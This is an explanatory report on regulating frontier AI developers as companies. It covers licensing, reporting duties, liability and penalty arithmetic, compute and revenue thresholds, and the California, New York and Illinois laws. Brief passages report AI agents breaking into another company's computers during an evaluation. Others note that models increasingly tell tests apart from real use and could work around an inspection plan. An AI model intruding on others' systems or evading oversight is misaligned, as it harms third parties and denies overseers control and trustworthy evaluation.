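# Regulating frontier AI developers as companies: licensing, reporting duties, liability and enforcement

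## What does it mean to regulate an AI developer as an ordinary company?

Frontier AI regulation is the enacted and proposed law governing companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of it borrows from how governments already regulate drug makers, airlines and nuclear plant operators. A government can require a company to get permission before it does something dangerous, report what it is doing, and pay the people it harms, and can punish it for breaking the rules. Governments have used these tools in other industries for decades but have only begun to apply them to frontier AI developers.

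*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text, images or audio. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, but definitions differ on how near it must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any model no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of standard tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes a model if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no numerical threshold because the boundary moves with the technology. Statutes need a criterion that lawyers can check, so they usually use the number of computing operations that went into training.

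The list of companies is short under any of these definitions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine in its *AI Safety Index* (2026): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) is stricter and treats only the United States and China as "producer states".

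AI developers have mostly governed themselves so far. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which are written accounts of how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Companies can withdraw voluntary commitments, which is probably the simplest argument for putting some of them into law. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger lines.

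### Why aim at the company

A trained model is a file of numbers with no address or bank account, and anyone who holds the file can copy it. A corporation is much easier to regulate. It is a legal person, which means, according to the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, that it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name, and must answer for its own obligations. It is also easy to find because founders in the United States have to file papers giving the street address of a registered office and the name of a registered agent, according to the legal reference site USLegal. The agent accepts legal documents on the company's behalf. A company also has officers who sign documents, employees who can testify, and records that a court can demand, all of which help the state enforce its rules.

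Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of punishment, give a practical reason to penalize the company rather than the individual engineer who cut the corner. An employee who faces a huge fine alone cannot pay it, so employee and employer together escape part of the cost. A company that faces the whole cost will police its employees through contracts and monitoring. But they add that an employer can punish its staff only financially, so threatening individuals with prison can still increase deterrence when the possible harm is far larger than anything an employee owns.

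The small number of developers also makes regulation easier. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) observe in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, that officials have fewer firms to watch in a concentrated industry, and that those firms have more capacity to comply and more reputation to lose. But big firms in concentrated industries also lobby well, and where newcomers can enter cheaply, rules that bind only the incumbents may push the activity towards less scrupulous providers.

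### The four tools

A licence is government permission that a company must obtain before it may lawfully begin an activity. If the company can't make its case, the activity remains prohibited. An American drug maker, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes that agency as one template for regulating AI, alongside the federal regulators of aviation and nuclear power, and describes how a developer might deal with officials at each stage of a model's development.

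A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give certain information to the government or the public. Makers of autonomous vehicles, for instance, must report crashes to the US road-safety regulator. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that the hard part of copying this for AI is defining the reportable event. A crash is easy to recognize, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for a system that writes software, answers medical questions and drafts legal letters.

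Liability is the duty to compensate people for harm. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out its two main forms. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, it pays whenever it causes harm, however careful it was. Courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. A demolition firm, for example, pays for a neighbour's cracked wall however well it planned the blast. Negligence is harder for courts to apply because they have to work out how much care was enough. A company that meets the standard also pays nothing for the harm that still happens, so negligence gives it no reason to do less of the risky activity. Shavell lists research and development among the kinds of conduct that are difficult to write into a standard of care, which is a problem for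 applying negligence to AI developers, whose work is largely research and development.

Enforcement is what the state does to a company that breaks a rule. A civil penalty is money the company pays to the state, separate from any compensation for victims. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop. If an oil shipper stores its cargo in substandard tanks, an agency with the right powers can fine it, and a court can order it to repair the tanks. In the most extreme cases, a business can lose its right to operate in a market. Licences and reporting duties depend on enforcement, because a company can ignore them if nobody can punish it.

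### Before the harm or after it

Licensing applies before anyone is hurt and compensation is paid afterwards, but compensation can also help prevent harm, because the prospect of paying damages changes what a company does now. The state can also impose penalties before or after an accident. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, it can punish an oil shipper for having a defective tank, or wait and punish the shipper if oil spills.

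Suppose a bad tank has a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion spill. If inspectors always catch bad tanks, a $10 million fine for the tank puts the same average cost on the shipper as a $1 billion bill for the spill. But a shipper worth $100 million can pay the fine and knows it can't pay the bill, so the bill deters it much less than it should. However, someone has to know the 1% chance to set the right fine, while the bill can be based on damage measured after the spill.

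For AI, people disagree about the 1%. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma" because a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for good data may leave the public exposed. Curl and Rozenshtein lean towards prevention where harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for a response. They add that developers are the first to bear the cost of preventive rules and typically pass it on to customers, whereas if the law waits, victims bear the harm first and then have to sue.

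*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) reduces the general choice between liability and regulation to four factors: whether officials or companies know more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. These factors conflict for frontier AI. Developers know their own models better than any official does, which favours liability, but a true catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns, which favours regulation. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) suggests that using both generally works better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and lawsuits are uncertain.

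### When a penalty deters

The arithmetic of punishment goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and the economist Gary Becker revived it in 1968. Take a company that cares only about money. It will break a rule if what it gains is more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. So a penalty deters only if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose skipping a safety test saves a developer $50 million in staff time and earlier sales, and the chance of being caught and punished is 20%. The penalty has to exceed $250 million ($50 million ÷ 0.2) to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. A $100 million fine has an expected cost of only $20 million, which leaves the company $30 million ahead on average. The penalty would have to exceed $100 million if the chance of being caught and punished were 50%, and $2.5 billion if it were 2%.

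Officials weaken deterrence both when they clear guilty companies and when they punish innocent ones. Suppose they wrongly clear 10% of the guilty companies they investigate and wrongly punish 10% of the innocent ones. Companies then have less reason to comply, because breaking the rules carries a lower expected penalty and complying no longer guarantees that they avoid one. Under Polinsky and Shavell's formula, the penalty for the skipped test would have to rise from $250 million to about $312 million to offset these errors.

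The right penalty also depends on the legislature's aim. It may want to stop a company from profiting from a violation, or to make the company treat the public's losses as its own. For the second aim, the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. If the skipped test causes $1 billion of harm on average and the chance of detection is one in five, the fine should be $5 billion.

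Companies fear losing their reputation as well as being fined. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts both in an example based on India's data-protection law. Its hypothetical company spends 100 million rupees a year on compliance. If it doesn't comply, it has a 15% chance of a breach that draws a sanction, which would mean a fine of 2.5 billion rupees and a loss of reputation worth another billion. Breaking the law therefore costs 525 million rupees on average, so the company complies, and it would keep complying until that chance dropped below about 3%. The figures are made up, but the conclusion seems sensible: where fines are already large, the weak point is the regulator's ability to detect violations.

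In the formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, and it is much cheaper because inspectors need salaries. Becker concluded that fines should be as high as possible. But Curl and Rozenshtein say that certainty of punishment matters far more than severity, and they advise governments to fund monitoring before raising penalties. They rely on a review of research on crime, and it's less clear that the finding applies to a corporation with a finance department. Still, a fine can't usefully exceed what the company can pay, so beyond that point any further deterrence has to come from detection.

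The state can use the same arithmetic to encourage companies to report their own violations. A company facing a 20% chance of a $250 million fine expects to lose $50 million by keeping quiet. If the state guarantees it a fine just below $50 million for reporting the violation, the company should do so. The state gives up almost no deterrence, saves the cost of an investigation, and may hear of the problem early enough to contain it.

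### What the tools take for granted

All of this rests on five assumptions, and frontier AI puts pressure on each of them.

- The law can say who is covered. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives training compute as an example of a yardstick that worked early on and then went wrong.
- Officials can learn what happened. They can easily check whether a developer submitted a model for review. Whether its internal practice matches its public promises is much harder to see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that AI laws have inherited from product regulation the idea that duties begin when something reaches the market, while a developer can put a powerful model to work inside its own offices without selling it to anyone.
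- The sanction hurts. It has to outweigh the gain, and the company has to be able to pay it. Economists call a company that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof".
- The company is within reach. A court in California has little hold over a laboratory in China.
- Someone can repair the harm, or prevent it in time. Damages presuppose a loss that money can make good.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that the oversight mechanisms of other industries fit frontier AI poorly because they were developed for things that changed more slowly, stayed inside one border, and posed risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo. It adds that an AI system under inspection can read the inspection plan and work around it, a problem no bank examiner has faced. This concern is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. *Who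 Can Say No?* still calls for licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions to be set in statute.

### The main positions

Some people think existing law is enough, because fraud, hacking and most other malicious uses of AI are already illegal and injured people can already sue. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replies that punishing only users would give developers almost no duty to prevent harm and leave the police to deal with a possible flood of new misconduct. A larger group wants new disclosure duties, an approach *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls "trust but verify". Disclosure has support from some people who fear human extinction and some who dismiss that fear. It has also done best in legislatures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the heaviest state bills failed,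 while modest ones built on published safety frameworks became law. Others want to require prior approval, as OpenAI did in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would introduce this gradually. Developers would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually need approval before starting, as rocket companies do before a launch.

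The last group thinks no regulation of companies will suffice and wants development paused or banned. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to do both, which has not become law. According to its one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced development would stop until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which the summary doesn't define but which usually means forced dissolution. Even this ban relies on company law, because its harshest penalty for companies works only against a developer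 that the state can find and dissolve. The new regulator would also closely resemble a licensing office, since it would review models before work could resume.

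## Which companies do the rules cover?

Legislators have three ways to define which companies an AI law covers. A use-based law applies to anyone who uses AI for certain purposes, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan. A model-based law applies to models with certain technical properties, usually the amount of computing used to train them, and therefore to whoever built them. An entity-based law applies to companies with certain characteristics, such as spending more than a set amount on AI research.

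Which companies the rules cover also depends on what "frontier" means. Toner and Fist, who summarized a series of expert workshops on the question in 2023, say it can mean either the most advanced models at a given time or all models above a fixed level of danger, a group that eventually includes models far behind the most advanced ones. They think the first is the more workable target. A threshold that identifies the most advanced models well can still be bad at identifying dangerous ones, and people who argue about thresholds often have different targets in mind.

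### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for the company, mostly by explaining what goes wrong with the alternatives.

One example of a use-based bill is HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and business users write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to things like banking, insurance or employment. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that a small firm advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Use-based rules also put the duty on the wrong people for some of the worst risks. If training produces a model that deceives people, its users can't easily detect the deception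 and may be the ones deceived.

A different problem with model-based laws is that a compute threshold can miss capable models. The threshold makes sense if a model's abilities depend mainly on training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was trained to work through a problem before answering and did better when given more time. That work uses computing power after training, so the threshold doesn't count it. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan are almost certain that California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would not have covered it.

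Training compute is also hard to count. A legislature would have to decide whether to include the computing one model uses to generate training data for another, and whether a failed run counts twice when the developer restarts it. It would also have to decide how to treat a model below the threshold if its design was discovered by a model above it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a legislature could settle all of these questions, but they worry that each state would answer them differently and that the answers would soon be out of date.

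Their deeper objection is that some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. Or it might own two models that would not be very alarming alone: one that can act skilfully on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker one that has it.

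One argument for regulating AI developers as companies is that they resemble banks more than drug makers. Once a pill leaves the factory, nothing the manufacturer does can usually make it more dangerous, so it makes sense to regulate drugs one by one. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, and American law regulates banks largely as institutions. A deployed AI system is more like the bank's product because its safety depends on continuous monitoring by the company that runs it.

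Their sample trigger covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say the figure is only illustrative and that legislators could count spending on computing instead. Under such a law, nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a "new" one. The company could report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in any of its systems, and file additional reports whenever it makes a decision that could greatly increase either.

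The most serious objection to a spending test is that it misses dangerous companies that spend little. If the ability to help design a biological weapon spreads to cheap models, a law aimed at five or ten American firms won't contain it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they don't have a very good answer, but they argue that the biggest developers would still create distinctive risks, so a law aimed at them would be necessary even if it weren't enough. They are defending a rule for companies at the leading edge, whereas the objection concerns any company whose models reach a fixed level of danger.

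### The thresholds now in law

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, classifies developers by the models they train and by their revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained one, or has started to. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies, so Google DeepMind has to count Alphabet's revenue.

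New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, uses the same two figures. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* describes the combination as an attempt to target companies with greater capability and wider effects. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

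Revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a company can train a very large model before it sells anything. A laboratory that had raised several billion dollars and trained such a model, but had no sales, would be a frontier developer but not a large frontier developer, so it would have fewer duties. The $1 billion spending test would cover it.

The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those with especially high-impact capabilities, and presumes that any model above the threshold has them. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a model below the threshold can also qualify. The European Commission can designate one based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

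Each of these laws also needs a rule for models built on top of other models. SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training run plus any fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model), reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has therefore used 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the law's threshold. But a company becomes a frontier developer only if it used that much computing itself, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model isn't covered.

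The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold of at least 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning at a cost above $10 million. Colorado's SB 205, a use-based law, went furthest. According to MultiState, it extended a developer's duties to anyone who intentionally and substantially modified an AI system.

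### Most Claude models fall below California's line

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. This is a problem for all the American laws. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so it is close to the total that SB 53 counts.

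SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. Kaplan wrote "most", and a company needs only one model above the compute threshold, or one such training run under way, to be a frontier developer. A commenter on the same LessWrong post says the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more compute than that. Anthropic's revenue is also far above $500 million, so it very likely remains a large frontier developer. The disclosure does change its duties for each model.

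| Duty under SB 53 | Which companies owe it | Does it extend to their models below 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | No, the framework has to cover only frontier models |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | No |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | No, the incident has to involve a frontier model |
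| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
| Leave whistleblowers free to report | All frontier developers | Partly, since employees can report any violation of the law |

The company test determines which developers have duties under SB 53, but those duties apply almost entirely to models that meet the model test. Suppose Anthropic trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, too few to meet the model test, and it turns out to be better at hacking than any earlier model. Anthropic would still have to maintain a safety framework for its frontier models. But SB 53 wouldn't require it to apply the framework to the new model, publish a report at release, or tell the state if the model caused a disaster. Anthropic may well do all of this anyway, but the public would again be relying on voluntary commitments.

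A company that keeps every one of its models below the line escapes completely, however large its revenue.

Ball and Ramakrishnan had described a hybrid like this, in which training one large model brings a company under the law and the duties then cover all its risky activities. They thought it could be a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 has this kind of trigger, but its duties are narrower. A legislature could fix most of this by changing "its frontier models" to "its models" in the list of duties, perhaps with an exception for small or specialized ones. The 10^26 test would still determine which companies are covered.

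### How fast a fixed line goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability out of less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years it takes

10^26 ÷ 6^t operations.

The computing needed to train a model with the same capability falls to about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. It drops below California's threshold almost at once and below the EU's after about 15 months. A $100 million training run would cost about $2.8 million after two years, even if computing became no cheaper. Many companies that could afford that would spend too little to meet the $1 billion test.

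The true rate could be higher or lower than six, and recent progress has been unusually fast. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for its models' error in predicting a fixed set of the company's own code. That error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Bigger training runs also reduce the error, so it doesn't measure efficiency directly, but the faster decline gives no reason to think the estimate above is too pessimistic.

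But the calculation holds capability fixed. Developers have also been buying more computing power, so the number of very large training runs can grow even as old capabilities get cheaper. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Their forecast may be too high, since Kaplan says outsiders have typically overestimated the computing used to train Claude. But the growth they predict seems right, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, also concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or keep raising the threshold.

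A higher threshold would spare ordinary companies with large but unremarkable models, but it would also exempt more of the small models that efficiency gains have made powerful, so no single threshold solves both problems.

In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill that would set the threshold at 10^25 operations and that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30 he said that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens this second argument, because most of the year's Claude models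 used less than ten times the proposed threshold and may not have exceeded it at all. Sacks's worry about start-ups still holds, because they will eventually cross any fixed threshold if their training runs keep growing. A revenue or spending test would protect them better than a higher compute threshold.

### Staying just under the limit

Compute thresholds also give companies a reason to try to stay below them. Toner and Fist compare these thresholds with an American banking rule that requires financial institutions to report transactions above $10,000. Many customers split large transactions into smaller ones to stay under the limit. Toner and Fist expect AI developers to find similarly creative ways to account for their computing if strict duties depend on the total.

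The ambiguities that Ball and Ramakrishnan list would let a developer count less of its training without lying. It could leave out failed runs, or have one model generate training data for another and count only the second model's training. If regulators suspected this, they would have to audit training records, which is expensive for both sides and doesn't make any model safer.

Developers could also try to evade a spending test by creating several companies and giving each one part of the research budget, so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators would cope, because the law has dealt with this trick for a long time. Banking regulators, for example, look at whether companies are under common control, and courts can sometimes ignore the formal separation between a company and its owners. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt would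 be obvious. This argument is fairly convincing for shell companies, but less so for ordinary bookkeeping. A conglomerate with a huge cloud business has some freedom to decide which data centres and engineers count as "AI research", although a company that spends $10 billion a year will find it hard to make that look like $900 million.

SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue together, so a company can't avoid the revenue threshold by splitting itself up. It doesn't explicitly do the same for computing power, because its definition of a frontier developer refers to the person who trained the model. A group that divided one training run between two subsidiaries might argue that neither was a frontier developer, though a court would probably be skeptical. Legislators could add up computing power across affiliates as well. They could also make it a crime to split a training run to avoid the rules,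 as Congress did for splitting bank transactions to avoid a report.

### Other ways to draw the line

An alternative to a compute threshold is to test what a model can do. Training compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for danger, so a capability test removes one source of guesswork. The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The second clause would have covered the efficient Claude models. It would also have covered more and more ordinary models over time, because it fixed the standard at 2024 levels. Legislators later removed the clause and required that a model also cost more than $100 million to train. This change protected smaller companies but excluded the cheap,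 capable models that the clause was meant to cover.

Capability tests also have practical problems. A developer can estimate its computing before training begins, but it can't be sure what a model will be able to do until training is well under way or finished. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) takes a middle position, recommending compute only as a first filter for choosing which models regulators examine. Evaluations would then determine what safety measures those models need. This is a reasonable use of a rough measure, but the filter has to select the right models, and a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded most of 2026's Claude releases.

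Another option is a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered covering every model within a factor of ten of that run, and found that this would capture a fairly stable 14 to 16 models a year. This avoids the rapid growth in covered models that a fixed threshold would bring, but applying it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers mostly keep secret.

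Some proposals combine several tests. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists six measures of a company's scale, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 employees working on AI. It also has a separate capability requirement. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which reviews California initiatives, describes an initiative of this kind under which a new state commission would set the capability threshold. Several measures of scale are harder to avoid than one. But if the law applies only to companies that also meet a capability threshold, it still depends on measuring capability, with all the difficulties that involves.

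A legislature can also let a regulator change the definition. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure as algorithms and hardware improve. An early version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general power to update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law instead has a state department recommend changes each year, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. According to *Legal Considerations*, an agency can act faster and with more expertise than a legislature, but its definitions are easier to challenge in court than a statute. An update power also helps only with the parts of the definition that the regulator can change. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the EU Act refers to "models", while risk may increasingly come from systems and agents built out of them.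 Changing the compute figure wouldn't address that gap.

Research spending looks like the best single test for identifying the leading developers, because it still identifies them when they change how they build models. It works best if the duties then extend to all of a company's capable models, including those it uses only internally. Covering a smaller company with an unexpectedly dangerous model seems to require something like the European Commission's power to designate individual models, although officials can use that power only after they learn that the model exists. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

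California may now extend its rules to more companies. In November 2026, the Governor of California published recommendations for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Read literally, that would remove the size threshold for at least some duties. The rules would then cover small developers of dangerous models, but the state would have to define "AI company" and decide, for example, whether a hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model is one.

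## What must developers report, and did the reporting laws work when tested?

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. The New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so it is the only one tested so far. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into another company's computers while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

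### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 is a pared-down version of State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the earlier bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut a model down completely before they began training it. They would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for a model that took $200 million of computing to train. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, adds that developers would have been liable for catastrophic harms.

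Critics said the "kill switch" was technically infeasible and would hold back open-source development. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it was a blanket restriction and poorly suited to the pace of the technology. He then convened experts to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They took no position on any bill, but Wiener redrafted SB 53 to follow their "trust but verify" approach.

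Legislators narrowed the new bill again before passing it. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes made to satisfy opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' assessments of their internal models confidential. They also limited certain categories of reportable incident to events that actually cause harm, a change that later proved very important. The final law did broaden the definition of catastrophic risk, from more than 100 deaths in an earlier draft to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

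Anthropic supported SB 53, while OpenAI, Meta and Google lobbied against it. Some opponents of SB 1047 praised SB 53 as more balanced, including Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI developers by their research spending. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

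### What SB 53 requires

Most of the duties in SB 53 concern "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow definition. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets a minimum size of harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause that harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
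- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

To count as catastrophic under the statute, a risk must involve both the specified scale of harm and one of the three listed causes, although the Future of Privacy Forum's summary presents these as separate kinds of catastrophic risk. Deaths from a chatbot's dangerous medical advice would not qualify, however many there were, because such advice is not one of the three causes.

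Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including identifying dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and managing risks from models it uses internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.

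When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in the system card, a technical document that the leading companies already publish with each new model, so the extra cost is probably small.

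A model used only inside the company doesn't need a transparency report. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. A company that hasn't done an assessment seems to have nothing to send, although it must still explain in its framework how it assesses these risks.

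Developers have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies don't have to tell the office about a specific and substantial danger that they discover before anything has gone wrong.

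The public will see little of this information. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an annual report of anonymized, aggregated incident data. The law covers so few companies that the office may have to omit most details to keep them anonymous.

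SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's, reduced the penalties and delayed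 enforcement until 2027. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the remaining differences minor but meaningful.

New York developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and they must report even if they only reasonably believe one has occurred (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). They must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay fees to fund it, and the office can issue regulations (Fisher Phillips, *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*). California's emergency office has no comparable general power to write rules for developers.

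Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act copies much of SB 53 and adds an annual audit by an independent third party. The framework and audit duties start a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
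|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining, or reasonably believing, that one occurred | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred |
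| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |

The Illinois audit is a different kind of duty because someone outside the company has to check its work, though AEI groups the three laws together. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets the unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

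The Illinois act guarantees the attorney general access only to the redacted version, so the official who enforces the law may see less than the auditor the company hired. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

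### The Hugging Face intrusion

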